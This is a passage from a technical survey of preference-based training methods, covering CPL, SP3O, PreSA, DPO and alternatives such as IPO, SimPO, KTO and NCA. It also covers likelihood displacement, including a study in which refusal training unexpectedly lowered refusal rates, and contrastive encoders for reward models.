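| Segments | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Recorded steps | 1.28 million | 160,000 |
| Comparisons | 10,000 | About 3.1 million |
| CPL's results when the policy receives exact positions | Better than earlier methods on 5 of 6 tasks | Better than with sparse data |
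| CPL's results when the policy receives images | Similar to a reward-model method on most tasks | Better than that method on 4 of 6 tasks, equal on 1 |

The reward-model method in the table is P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the answers and then trains a policy with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The regret labels shouldn't have hurt P-IQL, because a reward model trained on them approximates the advantage, which is easy to learn from. Hejna and colleagues also tried PPO, which used 3.84 million extra simulator steps but didn't consistently beat CPL. CPL also outperformed policies that imitated only the best recordings, so it did more than copy the best behaviour in the data.

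CPL also trained faster than P-IQL, taking 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 to learn from images on one graphics processor. It trained only a policy, with 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL also trained a reward model, a Q-function and a value function, for a total of 9.6 million parameters.

Adding comparisons between the same 5,000 segments improved CPL on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse, but its reward model was tuned for 10,000 comparisons and not adjusted for larger sets. On Door Open, the reward model no longer fitted the answers well when each segment appeared in 16 comparisons.

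An oracle can label the dense data with little computation, because it can calculate each segment's regret once and sort the segments. A person taking four seconds per answer would need about 3,500 hours to make all 3.1 million comparisons. Sorting the segments would save most of this time, because some answers then follow from others, but sorting 2,500 segments still takes at least about 24,600 answers, or 27 hours, even if the person never contradicts themselves. The sparse data needs 10,000 answers, 14 times the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected per robotics task.

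The reported success rates also depend on stopping training at the right time. CPL can overfit its fixed set of answers, so Hejna and colleagues ran the policy in the simulator throughout training and reported the highest point of the average learning curve. Choosing the best version of the policy this way requires new interaction with the environment, even though training does not.

### Tests with a few hundred human answers

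Hejna and colleagues tested CPL with human preferences on existing recordings of two simulated robots, Walker and Hopper. Each dataset had either 100 or 500 human comparisons, too few for CPL to learn from directly. Following An, Lee and others, they first trained a model to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs.

Like a reward model, this preference predictor is a separate network trained on people's answers, and the policy learns from its predictions. It isn't a reward model in the strict sense, because it evaluates whole segments and doesn't score single steps. The approach resembles SURF, in which a reward model labels extra pairs, and it carries the same risk of repeating the labeling model's mistakes.

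The table compares CPL with P-IQL and with Preference Transformer, whose reward model is a larger network that takes the whole clip as input. A score of 100 again means expert performance. The "replay" recordings come from an agent that was still learning, while the "expert" recordings also include skilled behaviour.

| Recordings | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
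| Walker, expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Hopper, expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on the expert recordings of Hopper but did badly on the replay recordings of Walker. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker answers don't follow the regret model, because a single person gave them by rules planned in advance. This may not be the whole explanation, since IPL, which assumes partial returns, also scored below its reward-model baseline on the same recordings, at 59.9 against 68.8.

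Another possible reason is how much good behaviour the recordings contain. CPL can only make recorded actions more or less probable, so it has fewer good actions to learn from if the agent rarely did well. CPL matched or beat the other methods on both expert datasets and fell behind Preference Transformer on both replay datasets. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations, and it is unclear how much, if at all, scores on such recordings depend on the human answers.

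### What CPL needs instead of a reward model

CPL trains a policy without a reward model, a value function or new interaction, but it needs a large collection of recorded behaviour that includes good actions, and many pairs in which the rejected segment is a plausible alternative. If people have labelled only a few hundred pairs, another model has to label the rest.

CPL also assumes that people judge by regret and that the developer knows how much those people discount the future. Hejna and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 in their experiments and acknowledge that discounting would be hard to explain to the people giving answers. A more practical limit is memory on the graphics processor. Long segments use a lot of it because the loss is computed from the policy's probabilities for every step of both segments at once.

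### SP3O: asking for new answers throughout training

Because CPL learns from fixed recordings, it can't ask people about the new behaviour that its policy produces. SP3O, the method by Assmus and colleagues, collects new comparisons after each round of training but still uses no reward model or value function. One round has four steps:

1. The current policy produces several trajectories, and the program cuts them into segments and draws pairs.
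2. Several evaluators compare each pair. If a share $p$ of them prefers the first segment, the program estimates the difference in quality as $D = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. The program adjusts the policy to make the better segment's actions more probable, with larger changes when $D$ is larger. It limits how far the probabilities can move from those of the policy that produced the segments.
4. After several such adjustments, the new policy produces the next batch of trajectories.

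If 35 of 50 evaluators prefer the first segment, $D$ is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Assmus and colleagues assume that people estimate how the current policy would continue, so $D$ includes both the rewards in the segment and those the policy would receive afterwards.

People may misjudge what happens after a segment ends, so its length matters. Assmus and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a policy's value is, with high probability, at most

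$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $L$ is the length of the segments, $N$ is the total number of steps that evaluators watch, $\nu$ is the largest mistake they make about the future, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Longer segments reduce the second term, because the mistake concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future. But they increase the first term, because evaluators see fewer segments in the same number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 to 50 steps reduces the second term from $0.96\nu$ to $0.61\nu$ and makes the first 3.2 times as large. In tests on HalfCheetah, the best length increased with the number of steps that evaluators could watch, as the bound suggests.

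Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O on three simulated robots with three other methods that have no reward model and compare whole trajectories. With the longest episodes, SP3O earned the highest average reward on each robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. They also trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using SP3O to compare single sentences. SP3O did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, which compares whole texts.

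The main drawback of SP3O is the number of answers it needs from evaluators. It showed them the same number of steps as P3O and the online version of DPO, but cutting trajectories into segments produces many more pairs. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, SP3O compared 900 pairs per round, while the other two methods compared 45. Each pair received 50 simulated answers, so 100 rounds used 4.5 million answers. The simulated evaluators also knew the rewards that followed each segment, which gave them unusually good information about what would happen next.

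Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O only suits tasks where feedback is easy to get. They suggest reducing the number of human answers by collecting answers from an AI system or training a preference model, though a preference model could have the same problems as a reward model.

### PreSA: separate labels for safety

A single choice between two segments can mix different concerns. A person may prefer a car that reaches its destination quickly even though it nearly hits another car. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore proposes PreSA, a safe version of CPL that uses two kinds of labels. A person chooses the segment that performs the task better and marks each segment as safe or unsafe.

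PreSA gives a segment a score $\psi(\sigma)$, which is high if the policy makes the segment's actions more probable than a reference policy does. The reference policy simply imitates the recordings. PreSA then treats the policy as a classifier that has to tell safe segments from unsafe ones. The probability of the correct label is

$$p(\sigma) = \text{logistic}\left(y\,(\psi(\sigma) - z)\right),$$

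where $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, and $z$ is the average score. If a segment scores 1 above the average, $p$ is 0.731 if the segment is safe and 0.269 if it is unsafe. Training minimises the CPL loss on condition that the average of $p$ is at least a chosen threshold $\delta$. The program enforces this with an adjustable weight, which increases the importance of safety whenever the average is too low.

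On a task where a drone flies in circles, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, below the benchmark's safety limit of 1. The reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSA on recordings from three collections of simulated tasks, with 10,000 pairs of segments per task. A program supplied the preferences and safety labels. The table gives average reward and cost for the tasks they list individually. It compares PreSA with a method that learns separate reward and cost models, and with one that imitates only the complete trajectories that were safe according to the true costs.

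| Method | SafetyGym: reward, cost | BulletGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSA | 0.22, 0.89 | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.44 |
| Learned reward and cost models | 0.24, 1.50 | 0.53, 1.71 | 0.39, 1.28 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.27, 0.63 | 0.41, 0.86 | 0.20, 1.20 |

PreSA was the only one of the three methods with an average cost below 1 in every collection, but it earned lower rewards than the learned models and still exceeded the limit on three of the ten SafetyGym tasks. In SafetyGym and BulletGym, imitating safe trajectories also kept the average cost below 1 and earned more reward than PreSA, without using any comparisons. However, imitation requires labels for which complete trajectories were safe, whereas PreSA used labels for segments.

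The simulated preferences came from summed rewards, although the CPL loss assumes that preferences reflect regret. Gong and colleagues argue that either score leads to the same best policy, but the two scores can still give different answers for a particular pair, as the corridor example in the previous section showed.

In a smaller test, people labelled recordings of simulated cars crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Gong and colleagues also asked them for a general preference covering both performance and safety, and trained CPL on those answers alone. People later judged the trained policies without knowing which method produced them. They rated 87% of PreSA's behaviour at the intersection and 83% on the U-turn as safe, compared with 80% and 73% for CPL. They also rated PreSA slightly higher at completing the tasks.

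These results suggest that separate safety labels help, but the evaluation used only 10 trajectories per method across three training runs, so the differences may be due to chance. PreSA also received more information per pair than CPL, with one preference and two safety labels instead of a single answer.

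## What preference data do contrastive losses for language models need?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model the way CPL trains a robot's policy, directly on pairs and without a separate reward model. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole answer is a single action. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives. Most change only the loss formula, but a few also accept data other than human-compared pairs, which affects how much labelling a developer has to pay for.

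### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

In the older, two-stage approach, developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to people's choices between answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and discourages it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

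DPO removes the reward model in four steps:

1. The best policy for this objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra reward of 0.2 makes an answer $e^2 = 7.4$ times as probable relative to the others.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible answer.
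3. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels.
4. The model in training takes the place of $\pi^*$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice.

The loss is easier to read with a short symbol for how much training has changed an answer's log-probability. If $g(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the gain of an answer, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gains of the preferred and the rejected answer, then

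$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{logistic}\left(\beta\,(g^+ - g^-)\right).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer has gained 2, and the rejected answer has lost 3. The difference is 5, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\text{logistic}(0.5) = 0.622$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.622 = 0.474$.

As in CPL, a pair changes the model more when the prediction is less certain or wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could produce degenerate text.

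### DPO saves computation, not labels

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of forum posts, they used human choices that other researchers had collected. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers and a human choice between them. The PPO baseline learned from the same kind of pairs. Both datasets are far larger than the 5,500 human choices used per Atari game in 2017.

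GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In direct comparisons between the two methods, people chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. DPO saved computation and engineering work because it needed almost no tuning and no sampling from the model during training.

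Ideally, the answers in each pair should come from the reference model. Developers using a public dataset often can't arrange this. The model that generated the answers in the dialogue dataset was unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference, which brings it closer to the data.

### DPO as CPL with segments of one step

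Hejna and colleagues derive the same loss from the regret model. In CPL, the advantage of an action equals $\alpha \log \pi^*$ because the objective includes a bonus for unpredictability. Replacing that bonus with a penalty for deviating from a reference model changes the advantage to $\alpha \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is $\alpha$ times the gain.

Now let each segment contain one action, and let both segments start in the same state. In text, this means two complete answers to the same prompt. No further reward can follow, so the advantage is simply

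$$A^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

The value $V^*(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the formula compares two answers. It equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the derivation above, with $\alpha = \beta$. Putting the gains into the CPL loss then gives the DPO loss exactly.

For longer segments, the formula sums the gains over several steps, so a developer could use it to compare whole conversations. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset with such comparisons. RePO, Kim and colleagues' regret-based loss, also extends DPO to partial answers.

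### How the preferred answer can become less likely

Like the CPL loss, the DPO loss depends only on a difference, in this case between the two answers' gains. If the preferred answer has a gain of −1 and the rejected one has a gain of −6, the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474. But the preferred answer now has only 37% of the reference model's probability, whereas with a gain of 2 it would have 7.4 times the reference model's probability. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

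In practice, DPO often pushes the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on this tendency. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both answers also falls on test data, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms in an experiment that the probability moves to answers unlike those in the dataset.

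Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it by training language models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

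| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Examples of words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

In the first three rows, the model moves towards the opposite answer. In the last row the change is harmless, since the model still agrees but writes the word differently.

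The cause is how a language model chooses words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and each word in its vocabulary also has a list. A word is more probable when its list and the embedding point in a similar direction. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what their lists share, and the remaining direction may be closer to the list for "Yes" than to the list for "No".

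For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score,

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over each answer. If $H^+$ is (2, 1), a similar rejected answer with $H^- = (2, 2)$ scores $6 - 5 = 1$, while a different one with $H^- = (1, -1)$ scores $1 - 5 = -4$. The researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Pairs with high scores made the preferred answers much less likely, and pairs with low scores made them more likely. Counting how many characters differ between the answers did not predict the effect.

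A drop in an answer's probability is sometimes appropriate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer wins comparisons more often than the model predicts, and lowers it otherwise. If the model predicts that an answer wins 80% of its comparisons and it wins 70%, lowering its probability is a correction. That can't explain the shift from "No" to "Yes", since "No" was always the preferred word.

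### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Likelihood displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to every unsafe request, and another model marked which answers were refusals. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, even though the only goal of the training was to make the models refuse.

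For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such pairs, which are similar to "No" paired with "Never", teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another and can make both less likely than compliance.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This raised the refusal rate the most.
- They added a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. This prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.
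- They used a different set of pairs, with answers from many models and labels from people. With this set, the preferred answers became more likely.

Filtering worked about as well when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. At those rates, a developer would need about 6,700 to 20,000 pairs to get 1,000 useful ones. Filtering may remove a smaller share of other datasets, because this one had so many pairs of refusals.

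Another remedy is to change the loss. The bias regulariser from CPL, which multiplies the rejected answer's gain by $\lambda$, also works with a reference model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, gains of 2 and −3 give a loss of 0.533, and gains of −1 and −6 give 0.598, so the two cases no longer have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues tested this version on simulated robots, not on text. *DPO-Shift* modifies the loss in its own way for language models, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model.

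### Losses for pairs: IPO and SimPO

Developers usually have one label per pair, so the data suggest that people would choose the preferred answer every time. DPO can then always lower its loss by widening the gap between the answers, which leads to overfitting. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) addresses this with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g^+ - g^- - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

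With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the gap is 5. The pair in the example has already reached it, so its IPO loss is 0 and it stops changing the model, while DPO would keep widening the gap. IPO therefore suits data with few or no repeated labels. It doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because gains of −1 and −6 also give a gap of 5. Razin and colleagues found this displacement in experiments with IPO.

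Simple Preference Optimisation (SimPO) needs pairs but no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \text{logistic}\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected answer is more probable as a whole, but the preferred one has the higher average per token, −0.8 against −1.0. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, the formula gives $\text{logistic}(2 - 3) = 0.269$, which is below 0.5 because the averages differ by only 0.2, less than the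 required $\gamma/\beta = 0.3$.

SimPO has no reference model, so it uses less memory, and developers don't have to choose a reference based on which model produced the pairs. But it also has no penalty for moving too far from a reference. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that developers must stop SimPO early to avoid overfitting.

### Single answers marked good or bad: KTO

Many products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer, with no second answer to compare. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO) can learn from such marks. It draws on prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one answer is

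$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \left(1 - \text{logistic}(\beta(g - z_0))\right) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U \left(1 - \text{logistic}(\beta(z_0 - g))\right) & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, so a good answer has to gain more than the average. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) explains that $\lambda_D$ weights the good examples and $\lambda_U$ the bad ones. A developer with nine good examples for every bad one can raise $\lambda_U$ to balance them.

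With KTO, a person reads one answer per label instead of two, but has to keep a steady standard across answers, as when rating clips. KTO also has an extra setting to tune, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that KTO's training procedure treats some parts of the loss as constants, which could keep training from converging.

It is less clear how KTO performs on data collected as individual good-or-bad labels. *GAW-PO* (2026) compared several losses and created its KTO data by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. Splitting discards information, since two good answers of slightly different quality get opposite labels. Such tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a thumbs-up button could replace comparisons.

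### Several scored answers: noise contrastive alignment

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) accepts any number of answers to a prompt, each with a score. For $K$ answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i \log \text{logistic}(\beta g_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log \text{logistic}(-\beta g_i)\right],$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the scores. Scores of 9, 7 and 2 might give weights of 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0. The first term raises answers in proportion to their weights, and the second lowers all of them equally. At the start of training, an answer therefore becomes more likely if its weight is above $1/K$, which here is true only of the first.

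For a pair, the preferred answer has a weight of 1 and the rejected answer has a weight of 0. The loss then depends on each answer's own gain as well as on the gap between them. The table shows the effect on the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$. In the table, the KTO loss is the sum of the two answers' losses, with $z_0$ and both KTO weights set to 1.

| Loss | Gains of 2 and −3 | Gains of −1 and −6 |
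|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| IPO | 0 | 0 |
| KTO | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| NCA | 1.274 | 1.285 |

KTO and NCA favour the case in which the preferred answer becomes more likely, though only slightly at this value of $\beta$.

NCA needs scores on a common scale, which people also find difficult to provide. A machine judge can produce these scores at low cost, but its errors then affect the weights.

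### Pairs that nobody compares

A program can also build pairs whose labels are known in advance. RLCD, which Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed in 2023, generates two answers from the same model. One prompt encourages the desired behaviour, for instance by asking for a harmless reply, and the other encourages the opposite. RLCD labels the answer to the first prompt as better without evaluating either answer. Because the prompts differ in this way, the answers tend to differ more than two samples from one prompt would.

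RLCD is a way of making preference data, not a contrastive loss. It uses the pairs to fit a preference model and then trains the language model with reinforcement learning. RLCD reports better results on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines than training with labels from an AI judge. The method needs a quality that someone can describe in a prompt, and the label is wrong whenever the model ignores the instruction.

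*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labels preference pairs by model size. Each pair contains one answer from a model with 3 billion parameters and one from a model with 1.5 billion, and the larger model's answer counts as better. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and to 62.4 with SimPO. Both models that produced the answers were smaller than the model being trained, so the pairs were useful because of the difference between the answers rather than the excellence of the better one.

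These labels require no human time, but they can only capture differences that a prompt or a choice of model can produce. They can't show what a particular person wants. To learn that, researchers have adapted preference losses to work with a few of that person's own choices.

### Why fresh pairs often work better than fixed ones

DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO normally learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose a model gives answer A to a prompt 5% of the time, B 5% of the time and C 90% of the time, but another model wrote the dataset, which contains only A and B. Comparing A with B covers only 10% of the model's answers. It doesn't show whether C is good, and training on it may even make C more likely. If the developer instead samples pairs of answers from the model itself, 99% of the pairs will include C.

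This coverage problem grows during training, because the model moves towards answers that were rare when the dataset was made. Collecting new pairs during training can correct this. If training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it start answering "Yes", that answer will appear in the next batch and a judge can reject it. New questions helped the 2017 method for a similar reason.

Theory and experiments mostly agree. Razin and colleagues note that the proofs of DPO's reliability assume data with good coverage, pairs collected during training, or data with a very particular structure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2024 studies by Tajwar and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues as evidence that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if developers tune it carefully and draw fresh answers from the model. These findings qualify the 2023 results, in which DPO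 outperformed PPO.

Training on fresh answers also gave better results in a more recent experiment. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The model solved 58.0% of the GSM8K test problems after training with SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws four new answers per problem, compared with 49.1% after training with DPO on fixed pairs. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so fresh answers may not explain the whole 9-point gap.

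Drawing answers from the model is not enough. The failed refusal training used the model's own answers, collected once before training, and most pairs were too similar to be useful. The set of answers from many different models worked better. A useful pair therefore contains answers that the current model might give but that differ clearly in what people care about. New pairs also need new labels, and a person can't label thousands of answers per hour as the model produces them. Developers would have to use a reward model or a machine judge, which would remove some of DPO's simplicity.

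### Do the losses differ under equal tuning?

Papers that introduce a new loss usually test it on their own choice of models and data, and may tune it more carefully than the losses they compare it with. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tested eight losses under the same conditions. It tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per loss, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how well the models summarised posts and followed instructions. After tuning, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse.

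The clearest difference was that losses comparing two answers, such as DPO, IPO and SimPO, did better than losses scoring each answer separately, such as NCA, mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to biases specific to each prompt. If a prompt makes both of its answers look good or bad, the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO, but remains when each answer is scored separately. Scoring answers separately makes it possible to learn from single answers, but it can give worse results when pairs are available.

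They also found that most of the methods need little supervised fine-tuning first. With 5 to 10% of about 208,000 example conversations, models reached at least 95% of their score with the full set.

Li's experiments used the same settings for every loss instead of tuning them for each one. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that two sizes of Qwen 2.5 solved.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
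|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst method for the small model and the best for the large one. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the settings may have contributed. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5 for SimPO, which sets a target gap of 5 in average log-probability per token. *GAW-PO* uses $\beta = 10$ and a target gap of 0.3. Li also has no reliable measure of variation between runs for the large model, because a software fault made repeated runs identical and Li repeated the corrected runs only for smaller models.

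In a separate test on the small model, Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives, with five runs each. None was significantly better after correction for the number of tests, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The best alternative scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, so the test may have missed a real improvement of that size. On harder maths problems, five of the main training methods differed by only 0.5 points.

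*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also tried several settings for SimPO, which still scored one point lower than DPO. Together, these comparisons suggest that developers with preference pairs gain little by replacing DPO, and should choose another loss mainly when their data isn't in pairs.

Developers still use DPO to train released models. Razin and colleagues count Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, as a successful application of direct preference training. *GAW-PO*, from October 2026, takes its training settings from the DPO recipe for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from 2025. It sets $\beta$ to 0.1 and makes one pass through the pairs in batches of 128.

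## Can contrastive training of representations reduce the number of labels?

CPL and DPO apply a contrastive loss to the policy. Other methods use one to train an encoder, a network that represents a whole segment as a short list of numbers called an embedding. Contrastive training places the embeddings of similar segments close together and those of different segments far apart. A reward model that takes the embedding as input can be small, so it has few weights to learn from people's answers.

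CRED requires someone to list features by hand. Contrastive training tries to learn features of this kind from data, but collecting that data can also take human work.

### Two losses and a small example

The triplet loss compares three segments. The anchor $A$ should end up closer to the positive example $P$ than to the negative example $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\right)$$

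Here $d$ is usually the squared distance between two embeddings, and the margin $\alpha$ sets how much further away the negative example must be. The InfoNCE loss turns the same comparison into a probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(A,P)/t)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(A,k)/t)}$$

The sum runs over the positive example and all the negative ones, sim measures similarity, and $t$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar examples from dissimilar ones.

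Suppose a robot arm carries a cup in three segments. It keeps away from a laptop in $A$ and $P$ but passes over it in $N$. The table shows possible embeddings before and after training, with $\alpha = 1$, $t = 1$ and the negative squared distance as the similarity.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $P$ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| $N$ | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
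| Squared distance from $A$ to $P$ | 2 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance from $A$ to $N$ | 1 | 2.25 |
| Triplet loss | 2 | 0 |
| InfoNCE loss | 1.313 | 0.127 |

After training, the first number is enough to tell whether the arm passed over the laptop. A reward model then needs only one weight, and a single comparison between $A$ and $N$ suggests whether that weight should be positive or negative for a particular person.

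The triplet loss stops changing the embeddings once the margin is met, whereas InfoNCE keeps changing them by smaller and smaller amounts. The methods tested below use the triplet loss or a similar loss based on differences between distances. They differ mainly in who or what decides which segments belong together.

### Contrasts from preference labels

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, take the contrast from ordinary preference labels. Their method, OPPO, trains three things on recorded behaviour:

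1. An encoder compresses each trajectory into 8 or 16 numbers.
2. A policy receives the current state and an embedding, and learns to reproduce the actions of the trajectory with that embedding.
3. A triplet loss moves one extra point, $z^*$, towards the embeddings of preferred trajectories and away from those of rejected ones. The same loss also adjusts the encoder.

The point $z^*$ represents ideal behaviour, so the policy takes it as input when the robot acts. OPPO needs no reward model. It assumes that people prefer the trajectory more like the ideal one, an assumption Kang and colleagues relate to judging by regret.

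OPPO was tested on recordings of three simulated robots with 50,000 scripted labels. An ablation isolated the contrastive step by stopping the labels from changing the encoder, so that only $z^*$ was trained on them. The average score on three datasets fell from 66.8 to 61.4. Most of the drop came from Hopper, and the HalfCheetah score hardly changed.

This gain in performance doesn't yet show that the contrastive step saves labels. On Hopper, OPPO's average score fell only modestly, from 94.4 with 50,000 labels to 83.6 with 500, but Kang and colleagues didn't report how the version without the contrastive step scored with 500 labels. OPPO also beat Preference Transformer on most datasets with human labels, but the two methods train their policies differently, so the contrastive step may not be the reason.

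*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the recordings of Hopper and similar robots because earlier research had found that policies can score well on them even when the reward is wrong. On seven Meta-World tasks with 1,000 scripted answers each, OPPO averaged 6% success and a plain reward model averaged 25%. The scripted teacher gave no preference between segments with similar rewards, which made the test harder than the original one.

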